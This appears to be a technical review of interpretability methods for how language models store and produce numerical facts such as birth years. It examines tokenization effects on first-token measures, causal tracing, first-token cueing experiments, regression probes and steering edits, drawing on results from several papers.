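On this test, a model that could recall only the century would score 1% with GPT-2's tokenizer and 100% with Qwen's. Someone comparing the two models by first-token accuracy might wrongly conclude that Qwen had learned almost everyone's birth year.

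False credit can also affect experiments on a model's internals. Researchers usually trace only facts that the model recalls correctly, since there is little point in looking for the source of a fact it doesn't know. If they check only the first digit, all 100 people pass this filter, and the researchers average over 100 supposedly recalled years when the model knows none of them. Something close to this may happen with obscure people, whose period a model might guess from a name or occupation.

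Park and Jo's stricter filter avoids this mistake by requiring the first token to be the entire answer, but it excludes every four-digit year in most current models. A first-token experiment on years in those models therefore needs a looser filter, which can let in facts that the model may not know.

### Pairs of answers with the same first token

Many experiments compare two answers. A researcher might patch a hidden state from a prompt about Albert Einstein, born in 1879, into a prompt about Carl Jung, born in 1875, to see whether the model's answer moves from Jung's year towards Einstein's. A common measure is the difference between the two answers' logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities.

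In Llama 3, 1875 and 1879 both start with the token 187, so the calculation subtracts the logit of 187 from itself and always gives zero. The patch could change the final digit from 5 to 9 without affecting the measurement. A researcher who averaged over many such pairs would underestimate how much the hidden state matters.

Leaving out pairs with a shared prefix solves this problem but creates another. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) studied facts that change over time. Their prompts give a year between 2010 and 2020. For example, the correct completion of "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" is Real Madrid, but with 2020 it is Juventus. They kept a pair of prompts only if the model gave the correct full name for both. But their measurements used only the first token of each name, and they excluded pairs whose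 names share that token.

When Niwa and colleagues patched the subject's hidden state from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another, the model shifted towards the answer for the first year. The result held in four models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Here the year is part of the question and the answer is a name, so excluding pairs whose answers share a first token probably does limited harm. It would exclude a player's move from Manchester United to Manchester City, for example, but most clubs' names start differently.

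If the answers were years, the same rule would distort the sample. There are 4,950 pairs of different years between 1900 and 1999. If the first token holds three digits, the rule would exclude the 450 pairs (9%) that share a first token, including 90 of the 99 pairs that are one year apart. The experiment would keep 1909 and 1910 but drop 1910 and 1911, and would mostly test whether the model distinguishes people born decades apart. If the first token is 1 or 19, the rule would exclude every pair.

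Extending the range to earlier centuries would restore some pairs. With years from 1800 to 1999 and first tokens of 18 and 19, each remaining pair would combine a person from the nineteenth century with one from the twentieth. A successful patch would then show only that the hidden state carries information about the century.

### Tracing the decade in place of the year

A first-token trace can also give a clear result for only part of the answer. If the first token of a birth year is 199, causal tracing finds the hidden states that help the model predict the decade. The last digit may depend on the same states or on others, and the trace doesn't show which. A trace reported as showing where a model stores birth years may therefore show only where it stores birth decades.

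The base rate also limits how large an effect the trace can measure. When noise hides the subject, the rest of the prompt usually still indicates that the answer is a year, so the probability of the first token may fall only to its base rate. If the base rate is b, the noise can then lower the probability by at most about 1 − b. In Heinzerling and Inui's sample of birth years, the largest possible drop is about 0.3 for 19, 0.7 for 193 and zero for 1. A city's name usually has a low base rate, so its probability can fall much further.

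Comparing effects across models can make this worse. Park and Jo put different models on one scale by dividing the probability that a restored state brings back by the probability that the noise removed. This ratio becomes unstable when the noise removes very little, so in part of their analysis they leave out facts whose original probability was below 0.1. The first digit of a birth year would pass this filter and still make the ratio unstable, because the model assigns 1 a high probability with or without the noise.

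Sometimes researchers choose to trace a prefix for good reasons. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) studied what a model takes the current year to be. They used OLMo 2 and prompts such as "What is the current year?" and "Date today:", each after two examples. They switched off attention or MLP updates over five layers at a time, at one token of the prompt, and measured the effect on three-digit prefixes such as 202. Their measure starts from the margin

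m = P(top prefix) − sum of P(all other three-digit prefixes),

where the top prefix is the most probable one before the intervention. The effect is the absolute change in m.

They tracked the prefix because, with 202 already in the text, the last digit could only produce a year from 2020 to 2029, however badly the intervention had disrupted the model's estimate of the date. Tracking the prefix detects a shift to another decade but can miss a shift within one.

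Other results in the same paper show that shifts within a decade do occur. When Van Adrichem and colleagues had models write the complete year, a small OLMo 2 model gave 2023 after ordinary fine-tuning but 2021 after fine-tuning on data with years removed. Both answers start with 202, so an intervention that changed one into the other might barely affect the margin.

The knockouts revealed no consistent pathway. The most influential tokens and layers depended on how the question was worded, and the first token of the prompt often mattered most even when it had nothing to do with time. This finding applies only to how OLMo 2 arrives at the decade, so the last digit could still follow a more regular pathway.

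Another task avoids the problem by putting the year in the prompt. After "In 1960 there", a model that places the present later than 1960 should continue with "was". After a future year, it should continue with "will" or another present or future form. Each of these verbs is a single token, so the first token contains the whole answer. The model never has to write a year, so the task only measures how it uses one it has read.

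### Supplying the first digits

Another way around an uninformative first token is to put it in the prompt and test what comes next. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, prompted GPT-2 small with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The prompt already contains the century, so the next token supplies the last two digits of the year, and any number above 32 makes sense.

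The task depends on how GPT-2's tokenizer splits years. It splits 1732 into 17 and 32, but it has single tokens for some common years, including 1700, so it never encodes the year 1700 in ordinary text as 17 followed by 00. Hanna and colleagues left out all single-token years for this reason and drew their start years from the twelfth to the eighteenth centuries. They also made sure that each prompt had at least one right and one wrong answer that the tokenizer would split into two two-digit tokens.

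On 10,000 prompts, the total probability of years after the start year exceeded that of the other years by 81.7 percentage points on average. Probability rose sharply just after the start year and fell again 15 to 20 years later, perhaps because wars and similar events in the training text rarely last longer than that.

To find out how GPT-2 does this, the researchers looked for a circuit, a small set of connected components that can perform the task. They replaced the inputs to one component at a time with those from a matching sentence whose start year ended in 01. A component that had helped the model rule out years before 1732 would then rule out almost none, and the model would make more mistakes.

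The circuit's two main parts are seven attention heads and the MLPs in layers 8 to 11, counting from zero. The heads carry the last two digits of the start year to the end of the prompt, where the MLPs raise the probability of larger numbers. The layer 8 MLP acts mostly through the later ones. Those in layers 9 and 10 favour all the numbers above the start year, while the one in layer 11 favours roughly the next 50. In layer 10, the ten most important neurons together produce a rough version of the comparison, which no single neuron makes alone.

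When only the circuit received the original sentence and the rest of the model received the version ending in 01, the margin was still 72.7 points. With the inputs swapped, it was −36.6, so the model gave impossible years more probability than possible ones. The circuit also responds to some prompts where it should not. Given an event that "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", with two digits in place of YY, GPT-2 still predicted a start year later than the end year.

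This is good evidence that GPT-2 can choose the later digits of a year sensibly, but a model could do well on the task without recalling when any particular war ended. The start year is in the text, and for 1732 there are 67 larger two-digit endings.

The task also fails to transfer to some other models. Haklay and colleagues report 100% accuracy for GPT-2 small and 0.0% for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Llama 3 splits years after the third digit, so it was presumably never trained on a two-digit token such as 17 followed by another two-digit token. It produced spaces after the prompt and gave the correct answer a low probability. The score of zero reflects a prompt that Llama 3's tokenizer would never produce from a complete year, so it is not evidence that the model cannot compare dates. Haklay and colleagues therefore used only GPT-2 for this task.

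A version for Llama 3 could end the prompt in 173 and leave one digit to predict, but it could then test only years in the same decade, the limitation that van Adrichem and colleagues wanted to avoid. In Qwen, the prompt could still end in 17 because the tokenizer separates all the digits. But after a start year of 1732, a next digit of 3 could lead to a possible end year, such as 1735, or an impossible one, such as 1731. The experiment would have to continue to the last digit to tell them apart.

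## Is a number chosen at its first token, as a name often is?

The best argument for the first-token convention is that a model's whole answer may already be fixed when it writes the first token, such as "Wash" for "Washington". Several experiments from 2026 support this for factual answers in general, most of which are names and other words. The few results on dates are less clear, and the way tokenizers split digits is a reason to expect numbers to behave differently.

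### Stored facts that a model fails to produce

A model that answers a factual question wrongly may never have learned the fact, or it may have stored it but failed to retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to tell these cases apart with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They called a fact encoded if a model could reproduce it after reading the passage that led up to it in the source. They called it known if the model could answer four questions about it without the passage. For a fact about a band's bassist, two questions asked for the bassist, and two named the bassist and asked for the band.

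Leading models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26% to 34% of them. When the models reasoned before answering, they still could not recall 11% to 12%. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they did not encode. Calderon and colleagues conclude that retrieval now limits these models more than storage does.

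Some of the 2,150 facts are dates, but the main results combine all types. A model can also fail on a date fact without getting a number wrong, because only two of the four questions ask for the date. The other two supply it and ask for something else.

### Supplying the first token

If a model has stored an answer but cannot start it, giving it the first token should help. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Tip of the Tongue* with a method they call First-Token Cueing. They began the model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue, always taking the most probable next token. If the answer is Leonardo da Vinci, for example, the reply might start with "Leon". The title refers to people who cannot produce a word they know until someone gives them its first sound.

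The researchers tested 16 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. The 13,635 English questions came from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and WebQuestions. A separate language model graded the answers. The main results leave out answers that fit in one token, since the cue would reveal the whole answer. The table shows the smallest and largest model in each family.

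| Model | Errors without the cue | Errors the cue corrected | Correct answers the cue spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 10,875 of 11,593 | 21.6% | 37.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3,856 of 11,593 | 44.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,160 of 12,253 | 44.2% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,058 of 12,253 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 10,554 of 12,411 | 31.9% | 19.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4,006 of 12,411 | 44.5% | 4.8% |

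In 13 of the 16 models, the cue corrected between 40% and 50% of the errors. The exceptions were the three least accurate models: Gemma 3 270M, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B. Among the other 13, larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected about the same share of them.

Giving a model the first token of the correct answer helped more than giving it further tokens. For each error, Sok and colleagues looked for the shortest opening of the correct answer that fixed it. In Llama 3.1 8B, one token was enough for more errors than all longer openings combined. Even for answers of five or more tokens, one token was the most common length needed in 13 of the 16 models.

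For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the model's uncertainty, measured as entropy, was also highest at the first token and then fell sharply. Some fall is expected, because any opening limits what can follow. It is more telling that first-token entropy separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as the average entropy over the whole answer, while entropy at the second and third tokens did much worse. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the first token scored between 0.63 and 0.83 across the 16 models.

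Sok and colleagues cite two earlier findings that support the same conclusion. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, found that the first token of a made-up passage carries the strongest signal of error. Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, found that a model commits to an answer at the first step of writing it, and that errors often occur when the model's probability is spread over several wordings of an answer.

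### Is the cue only a hint?

The cue also reveals part of the answer. Someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with P can guess Paris without knowing the fact. A correction therefore does not prove that the model had stored the answer, and Sok and colleagues ran several checks to see how often it had.

The researchers first ruled out simpler effects of supplying the start of the model's reply. A random first token lowered accuracy by 22.7 percentage points on average. In the two larger Llama models, a plausible but wrong first token lowered it by 7 to 15 points. A neutral opening, "Given the question, my answer is:", made almost no difference in Llama 3.1 8B.

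Next, they compared the cue with the model's own candidates for the first token. They took the most probable first tokens, enough to cover 95% of the probability, and had the model complete each one. They counted an error as recoverable if any completion was correct. The table separates errors by whether any of the candidates could have led to the correct opening. When none could, a completion might still be correct because many answers have more than one acceptable wording.

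| Model and type of error | Share of errors | Corrected by the cue | Recoverable from the model's own candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, correct start among candidates | 43% | 54.0% | 63.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, correct start missing | 57% | 40.4% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, correct start among candidates | 41% | 49.6% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, correct start missing | 59% | 44.6% | 22.6% |

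In about two-fifths of the errors, the right opening was among the model's candidates, but the model produced a different one. In the rest, the right opening was not among the candidates, and the model answered correctly when given the cue. The cue is most likely to have worked as a hint in these cases.

If the gain came from the cue hinting at the answer, the cue should help most when only one answer starts with its token. Sok and colleagues counted how many different answers in each dataset started with the same token. They then measured how far accuracy with the cue exceeded the best accuracy possible from the model's own candidates. The figures below show this difference, in percentage points of exact match, for questions where the correct start was missing from the candidates.

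| Answers sharing the first token | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8.4 | +8.1 |
| 2–5 | +15.8 | +14.3 |
| 6–20 | +15.3 | +10.3 |
| 21 or more | +0.6 | +1.6 |

The gain was largest for tokens that several answers share, so the model must have used the question to complete them. But the gain almost disappeared when 21 or more answers shared the token. Such a token provides little information about the answer, as "The" would. The analysis covers only tokens of at least three characters.

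The researchers also tested the models without a cue by letting each one reason its way to an answer 16 times. They counted an error as solved if any attempt succeeded. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 62% and 47%. The models could therefore reach the right answer without the cue for most of the errors it had corrected, although some attempts may have succeeded by luck.

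The most direct check is the crossed-cue control, which Sok and colleagues ran on four models. They paired questions that called for the same type of answer and whose correct first tokens were missing from the model's candidates. They gave each question its own correct first token in one run and its partner's in another. For example, a question about the Olympic host city Paris might get P in one run and L, from its partner's answer London, in the other. The main comparison uses questions where the model had given the two first tokens similar probabilities, within a factor of about 2.7.

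Correct and incorrect cues changed the model's answer about equally often. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correct cue changed 74% of answers and the incorrect cue 78%. However, the models continued the correct cue with lower average entropy in 60% to 67% of questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. Choosing the continuation with lower entropy recovered between a third and two-thirds of the gain from the correct cue. The models' predictions thus often distinguished the correct cue from the incorrect one, even though the models would not have produced the correct cue themselves.

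The models could rarely identify the correct opening themselves. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers tried starting the answer with each of the 26 letters and ten digits. At least one of these openings led to the correct answer for 64% of questions, but using the model's own scores to choose among them raised accuracy by only 2.1 points. When the model had originally started with the wrong character, it continued the correct one more confidently than the wrong one in only 40% of cases.

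For multi-token answers as a whole, this is good evidence that models often go wrong at the first token. It supports using that token to study errors in recalling names. It does not show that the first token always determines the answer, since more than half of every model's errors remained after the cue.

### How deep in the network each token appears

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, also provide evidence by measuring how many layers a model needs to produce each token of an answer. They used the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens that adds a trained correction at each layer to make early hidden states easier to read. For facts the models recalled correctly, they recorded the first layer at which the lens ranked the eventual token highest.

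One-token answers emerged at around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama 3 8B, while the first token of a longer answer emerged at about layer 25 in both. Later tokens emerged at earlier layers than the first. In Pythia's three-token answers, the first token emerged at about layer 27 on average, the second at 20 and the third at 12. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token emerges later because the model also has to anticipate the tokens that will complete the answer.

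This is consistent with a model mostly choosing an answer at its first token. However, the averages for different positions come from different sets of prompts. For two-token answers, Pythia's sample contains 353 prompts for the first token and 2,085 for the second. The second-token average may therefore include a larger share of hard facts, in which case the true difference in depth is larger than measured, or a larger share of answers with predictable endings, in which case it is smaller. When the models recalled a fact incorrectly, longer answers no longer needed more layers, although the second token of a two-token answer still emerged at an earlier layer than the first.

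### Does the first token fix what follows?

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the convention more directly in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, because their method relied on it. The method is meant to undo selected changes to a model's stored facts. It adjusts the model using only its next-token predictions, on the assumption that the first token largely determines the rest of the answer.

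To check this, they edited facts from CounterFact in a model and compared the edited model with the original. The two agreed on the first token for only 0% to 7% of facts, as expected after successful edits. The researchers then made the edited model start with the original model's first token and compared up to ten tokens of the text that followed. Agreement on this text ranged from 37% to 57% across three models and four editing methods.

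Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the first token strongly influences the continuation. That is plausible, but about half of the continuation still differed, so the first token did not fully determine it. The test also provides little evidence about the later tokens of an answer. Park and Jo's counts showed that nearly all of CounterFact's answers fit in one token, so most of the text being compared comes after the answer. In one of the paper's examples, the answer is "Swedish" and the continuation is a sentence about North Germanic languages.

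### Measured results for dates and numbers

Of the 13,635 English questions in the cueing experiments, 937 ask for dates and 497 for other numbers, together about a tenth. Sok and colleagues do not report how many errors the cue corrected for either type. Gupta and colleagues break down their results by token position but not by type of answer. These studies therefore do not measure where recall of a number goes wrong.

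The crossed-cue control provides one figure for dates. As an additional check on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers added the differences in confidence for both questions in each pair. The total favoured the correct cues in 72.2% of 873 pairs. Dates had the lowest share of any answer type, at 64.2%, and titles of works had the highest, at 80.9%.

A date's correct start therefore seems to help the model less than a title's does, but the difference may partly be random variation. If dates made up the same share of the pairs as of the questions, there were about 60 date pairs, and the 95% confidence interval for dates would run from roughly 52% to 75%. Even the low end would be slightly above chance, so the model may sometimes recognize the right start of a date too.

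Formatting also complicates the figure. If the reference answer starts with the year but the model would have started with the month, the reference's first token can be missing from the model's candidates even though the model knows the date. The control uses only questions where that token is missing, so it may include some whose answers the model knows. Yeom and colleagues describe this kind of error, in which probability is spread over several ways of writing the same answer.

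Grading also affected numeric answers. The researchers checked 200 of the grader's verdicts on questions from MKQA, a multilingual collection, and found that it had rejected 13 answers they considered correct. Five of these gave only the year instead of the full date, such as "1776" for 1776-07-04, and one gave 114,000 instead of 114,194. The researchers' own standard therefore did not require an exact number.

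### What the digits of a year imply

The rest of the comparison with numbers is inference. Because of how the method works, a cue cannot correct an error if the model had already written the right first token. In the English experiments, an average of only 7.4% of errors began with the right token. The proportion should be much higher for years, because most wrong guesses about a year have the right first digit and many have the right first three.

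The earlier example of 100 people, one born in each year from 1900 to 1999, shows how this would affect the results. In these experiments the answer opens the reply, so no space comes before it. The cue for 1997 would be 199 in Llama 3 and 1 in Gemma or Qwen. The table gives the number of errors the cue would correct for three imaginary models.

| What the model does without a cue | Errors | Corrected by a three-digit cue | Corrected by a one-digit cue |
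|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the century and always answers 1950 | 99 | 9 | 0 |
| Knows the decade and always ends the year in 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Has stored the year but starts with the wrong decade | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The 9 in the first row assumes the model still ends the year in 0 after the cue has given it the decade. The last row is the numeric version of a word on the tip of the tongue, which a three-digit cue would always reveal but a one-digit cue would always miss. If Qwen showed no improvement on birth years, it could still have stored them. A fair test would supply the first three digits as three tokens.

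Giving Llama 3 a single digit would not make the two models comparable, because its tokenizer does not start a four-digit year with a single digit. Sok and colleagues had the same problem with words. When they gave Llama 3.1 8B only the first character of the answer, as a separate token, accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points. Given the G of George Carlin, for example, the model wrote Gore Vidal.

A hundred years start with the token 19, which would put it among the tokens shared by 21 or more answers, where the cue's advantage almost vanished. This is only an analogy, because the analysis excluded two-character tokens. The token 199 is long enough to be included, but only ten years start with it. If the answers are plain years, it would fall in the group shared by 6 to 20 answers, where the cue still had an advantage of 10 to 15 points.

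This count probably overstates how much 199 narrows down the answer. Words that start with "Mar" include Mars, Maryland and March, and a question about a planet rules out all of these but Mars. But all ten years from 1990 to 1999 fit a question about a year. The question can narrow them down only if the model has stored something about the event or person, so 199 may behave more like a token shared by many answers than its count suggests. Sok and colleagues describe the count as only a rough guide to how many plausible answers a token leaves open.

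Results from other languages also suggest that a one-digit cue would be weak. On MKQA, the cue raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 72B by 18.3 points in English but only 3.7 points in Russian. With Qwen's tokenizer, 88% of the Russian answers start with a single-character token. The researchers think this explains the small gains in Russian, because one Cyrillic letter narrows down the answer less than a longer English token. The first digit of a year usually narrows down the answer even less.

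Many of MKQA's English answers may start with numbers. With Qwen's tokenizer, 47% of these answers start with a single-character token, compared with 20% with Llama 3's. The two tokenizers produce first tokens of similar lengths on the three main English collections, so most of this difference probably comes from numbers, which only Qwen's tokenizer splits into single digits. If so, about a quarter of the answers start with a number of two or more digits. Qwen's average gains in English are still large, but they could come almost entirely from the other three-quarters.

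The evidence on depth may not apply to numbers either. Gupta and colleagues found that common tokens dominate the predictions of early layers and that predictable words emerge in earlier layers than content words. The first digit of a year is both common and predictable, so in Qwen it might emerge early, while the decade digit might take more layers. That would reverse the usual order for names. In Llama 3, the token 199 already identifies the decade, so it might emerge late, as the first token of a name does.

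Shared first tokens also make edits harder to undo. If someone edits Llama 3 to change Einstein's birth year from 1879 to 1875, the first token is still 187, so a method like Jiang and colleagues', which restores only the first-token prediction, would have almost nothing to correct.

The position of greatest uncertainty should also depend on how much of the year the model has learned. If it has learned the century but not the decade, entropy would be low at the first two digits in Qwen and higher at the third, while in Llama 3 the uncertainty would appear at the first token. If it has learned the decade but not the exact year, the uncertainty would move to the last digit in both models. The finding by Snel and Oh could still hold in that case, because it concerns the first token of the error, which is the 5 when a model writes 1995 instead of 1997.

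## What does the model know about the number before it writes a digit?

Llama 2 writes every digit as a separate token. When it gives Karl Popper's birth year as 1902, the 2 appears only in the fourth token, but the model may have held the whole year in its hidden states while it was still processing the question. Counting bits per token shows only where the output reveals a number, so researchers have to read or edit hidden states to find where the model holds it.

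A model's hidden states can contain more than its output shows. *Inside-Out* (2025) tested how well different methods rank correct answers above incorrect ones. In all three models, a method that used internal states did better than any that used only outputs, with an average relative gap of 40%. That result covers factual answers in general. The founding experiment on numbers is by Heinzerling and Inui, whose sample questions appeared earlier.

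### Reading a birth year from a name

Heinzerling and Inui studied six properties: birth year, death year, population, elevation, longitude and latitude. For each, they sampled 1,000 entities from the most popular tenth, measuring popularity by a combination of Wikipedia article length and number of connections in Wikidata. They asked Llama 2 13B about each entity and recorded the number it gave, along with the hidden state at the last token of the entity's name, about 30% of the way through the layers. This state is a list of 5,120 values that the model computes before it writes any of the answer.

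To look for the answer in the state, they used partial least squares regression. For birth years, it works like this:

1. Find the direction in the 5,120-dimensional space along which the hidden states vary most closely with the years the model gave.
2. Record each person's position along that direction as a score.
3. Remove what this direction accounts for, and search what is left for the next direction. Continue until there are k directions.
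4. Predict the year from a weighted sum of the scores t₁ to tₖ:

predicted year = average year + c₁t₁ + … + cₖtₖ.

Principal component analysis, a more common method, picks the directions along which the states vary most, whether or not that variation relates to years. It needed far more directions to predict the answers.

The measure of fit is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average).

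Perfect predictions give an R² of 1, and always predicting the average gives 0. With seven directions, R² for birth years was 0.91. The best R² was at least 0.79 for every property except elevation, which reached 0.43. The fit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the answers or replaced the states with random vectors, so it was not a side effect of having thousands of values to choose from.

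When the model reaches the end of the name in "In what year was Karl Popper born?", it has not yet read "born". Its state there can reflect that the question asks for a year, but the model could only guess from "was" which year the question is about. The state may therefore hold something about when Popper lived, and not specifically his birth year.

### Changing the answer by editing the name

To test whether the model uses these directions, Heinzerling and Inui added a multiple of one direction to the hidden states around the name and let the model answer. They edited five neighbouring layers at once, because later layers can partly undo a change to a single layer. The edits covered up to four tokens, all in the question: the last token of the name, up to two before it and one after it.

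The table shows some of the answers for Popper. Edit sizes of 1 and −1 mark the ends of the range that the researchers took from their training data. The last row gives the Spearman correlation between edit size and answer over all the edits. It would be 1 if every larger edit gave a later year, and it is lower when the year stays the same over several edits, as often happens along direction 2.

| Edit size | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 5 | Direction 6 |
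|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1941 | 1955 | 2012 | 1929 |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1940 | 1964 | 1929 |
| 0.2 | 1902 | 1902 | 1929 | 1902 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 1902 | 1882 | 1902 |
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1902 | 1880 | 1906 |
| Correlation | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.39 |

Going from 1902 to 1955 changes the last two digits, and going from 1902 to 2012 changes the first three. A single edit to the question therefore changed several answer tokens together and still produced a well-formed year.

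The edits to Zittau's population, mentioned earlier, changed even more of the answer. Upward edits moved it from 40,000 to 10 million, then to 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion, while downward edits moved it to 25,000 and then 12,000. Measuring only the first token would have missed most of these changes.

These results show that the hidden states at the name influence the whole number, but not that every digit was fixed before the model wrote the first. The model can attend to the edited name again at each digit, so the edit may have affected each digit separately.

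The edits were also imprecise. Popper's birth year stayed at 1902 for small edits along direction 1, then jumped to 1929. Further edits in the negative direction took it to 1619, then 1888, then 1815. Along direction 2, positive edits moved the year, but the largest negative edit left it at 1902. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the jumps may come from tokenization and from numbers that are common in the training text, such as 1.3 billion, once the population of China, and 7.5 billion, once that of the world.

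Across 100 entities not used to fit the directions, the average rank correlation was 0.84 for birth year, 0.65 for population and 0.88 for elevation. Elevation had the worst regression fit but one of the most consistent responses to editing. Rank correlation measures only whether the answers move in the right order, so an edit can reliably raise the model's answer for a town's elevation even if the regression predicts that elevation poorly.

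Two later papers add to the evidence that models use these directions. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) found that edits along the first direction for birth year, death year or latitude changed three models' answers to questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" A rough magnitude is enough to answer most such questions, because the model does not have to write a year.

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, steered Llama 2 7B towards particular years. Modell used the release dates of songs, films and books to represent time as a curve in three dimensions instead of a straight line. For each target year from 1950 to 2020, Modell added the matching point on the curve to the hidden state at the last token of a work's title, one layer at a time. The test covered 1,400 works and measured the probability of every complete year from 1945 to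 2025, so it did not depend on the year's first token.

The edits raised the probability of years near the target. They worked best around layers 8 and 14, much less well after layer 15, and not at all from layer 20 onward in the 32-layer model. By then, the model had presumably already copied the relevant information from the title to later positions, which fits the three-step account of recall by Geva and colleagues. But Modell counted any year within two of the target as a success, so the experiment doesn't show whether steering can set the last digit.

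### How precise is an R² of 0.91?

An R² of 0.91 leaves a typical error of √(1 − 0.91) = 0.3 standard deviations. The error in years depends on how widely the birth years are spread. The table shows two cases, assuming normally distributed errors. The second uses the ten people from Heinzerling and Inui's printed sample.

| Birth years | Standard deviation | Typical error at R² = 0.91 | Predictions that round to the right year | R² needed for 95% to do so |
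|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1999, evenly spread | 29 years | 9 years | 5% | 0.99992 |
| Ten people from Wikidata | 107 years | 32 years | 1% | 0.999994 |

In the twentieth-century case, a prediction would fall in the right decade only about 42% of the time. The regression can therefore estimate a birth year to within about a generation, but cannot determine its last digit.

A probe's R² can't show that the last digit is missing from the hidden state, because that digit barely affects the score. For years spread evenly over a century, the last digit accounts for 1% of the variance, so a probe that always predicted the middle of the correct decade would have an R² of 0.99 with no information about the last digit. Since recovering the digit would reduce squared error only slightly, a regression that minimizes this error may not recover it, even if the hidden state contains it.

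Heinzerling and Inui fitted the regression to the years Llama 2 gave, whether or not they were true. If the model gave a wrong year and the regression predicted the same wrong year, that counted as a success. This is a sensible choice for studying how the model arrives at its answers, but it means the R² of 0.91 doesn't measure how accurately the model recalls people's birth years.

### Dates read from names alone

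In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fitted probes to true dates using ridge regression, a linear method that discourages large weights. They gave Llama 2 models only a name or title, with no question, and took the hidden state at its last token. The data included the death years of 37,539 historical figures over about 3,000 years, and the release dates of 31,321 songs, films and books since 1950.

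The fit improved through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and it was better in larger models. The table gives R² on held-out entities for linear probes and for small neural networks, which can also fit nonlinear patterns.

| Model | Death year, linear | Death year, nonlinear | Release date, linear | Release date, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.788 | 0.746 |
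| Llama 2 13B | 0.804 | 0.818 | 0.806 | 0.808 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.885 | 0.884 |

Asking for the date in the prompt made little difference, so the models seem to compute a rough date for a name whether or not they need it. Gurnee and Tegmark take the small gap between linear and neural-network probes as strong evidence that the models represent time linearly. This evidence is convincing for rough dates but weak for exact years, because the neural-network probes also predicted each date as a single quantity and would have gained almost nothing from finding its last digit.

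In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) reran the death-year experiment on Llama 2 7B. The probe's R² was 0.78, close to the original result, but its median error was 95 years. Because the death years span nearly 2,800 years, knowing only the century in which each person died would give an R² that rounds to 1.00. The correlation between predicted and true death years was 0.12 among people who died in the same century and 0.02 among those who died in the same decade.

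Barenholtz then removed the century information from the hidden states and trained a new probe on what remained. Its correlation within centuries was only 0.13, so the century information had not simply been masking more precise information about the year. But many of these people are obscure, and Barenholtz did not check which death years Llama 2 could state correctly. The probe may have found no exact years because the model had never learned most of them.

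A much simpler system than Llama 2 can estimate death years about as well. Wikipedia2Vec gives each Wikipedia article one fixed vector, based on the words around links to it and the articles it is linked with. On the people it covers, a linear probe on these vectors reached an R² of 0.80, compared with 0.82 for Llama 2. People who lived at the same time appear in text alongside the same events and contemporaries, which is enough to place them roughly in time.

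Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation for this kind of pattern in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. How often two points in time appear together in text depends mainly on the interval between them. They prove that, as a result, the word vectors for months form a circle and those for historical years form a smooth curve. A model could therefore learn a rough timeline from word statistics without storing anyone's exact dates.

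### One date or several?

Directions found by regression also affect more than one property. Edits along Heinzerling and Inui's birth-year directions changed the death years that Llama 2 13B gave, with an average correlation of 0.68. Some of this is reasonable, since people born later usually die later. But edits also affected less closely related properties. In the 13B model, the correlation averaged 0.85 for the targeted property and 0.58 for the others. In the 7B model, the averages were 0.65 and 0.53. The smaller model may have a general direction for numerical size, which it converts into a year or a population depending on the question.

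In *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) extended this work to two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They trained a probe on one property and tested it on another. Their data covered 402 people with a known birth year, death year and start of working life, and 777 places with five known properties.

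A probe trained on when people started work predicted their birth years more accurately than a probe trained on birth years did. Partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities are related after allowing for a third, can help separate the two properties. In Llama 3.1 8B, the work-start probe's partial correlation was above 0.4 with birth year but below 0.2 with the start of work. The birth-year probe was more specific: its partial correlation was above 0.3 with birth year and below 0.2 with the start of work.

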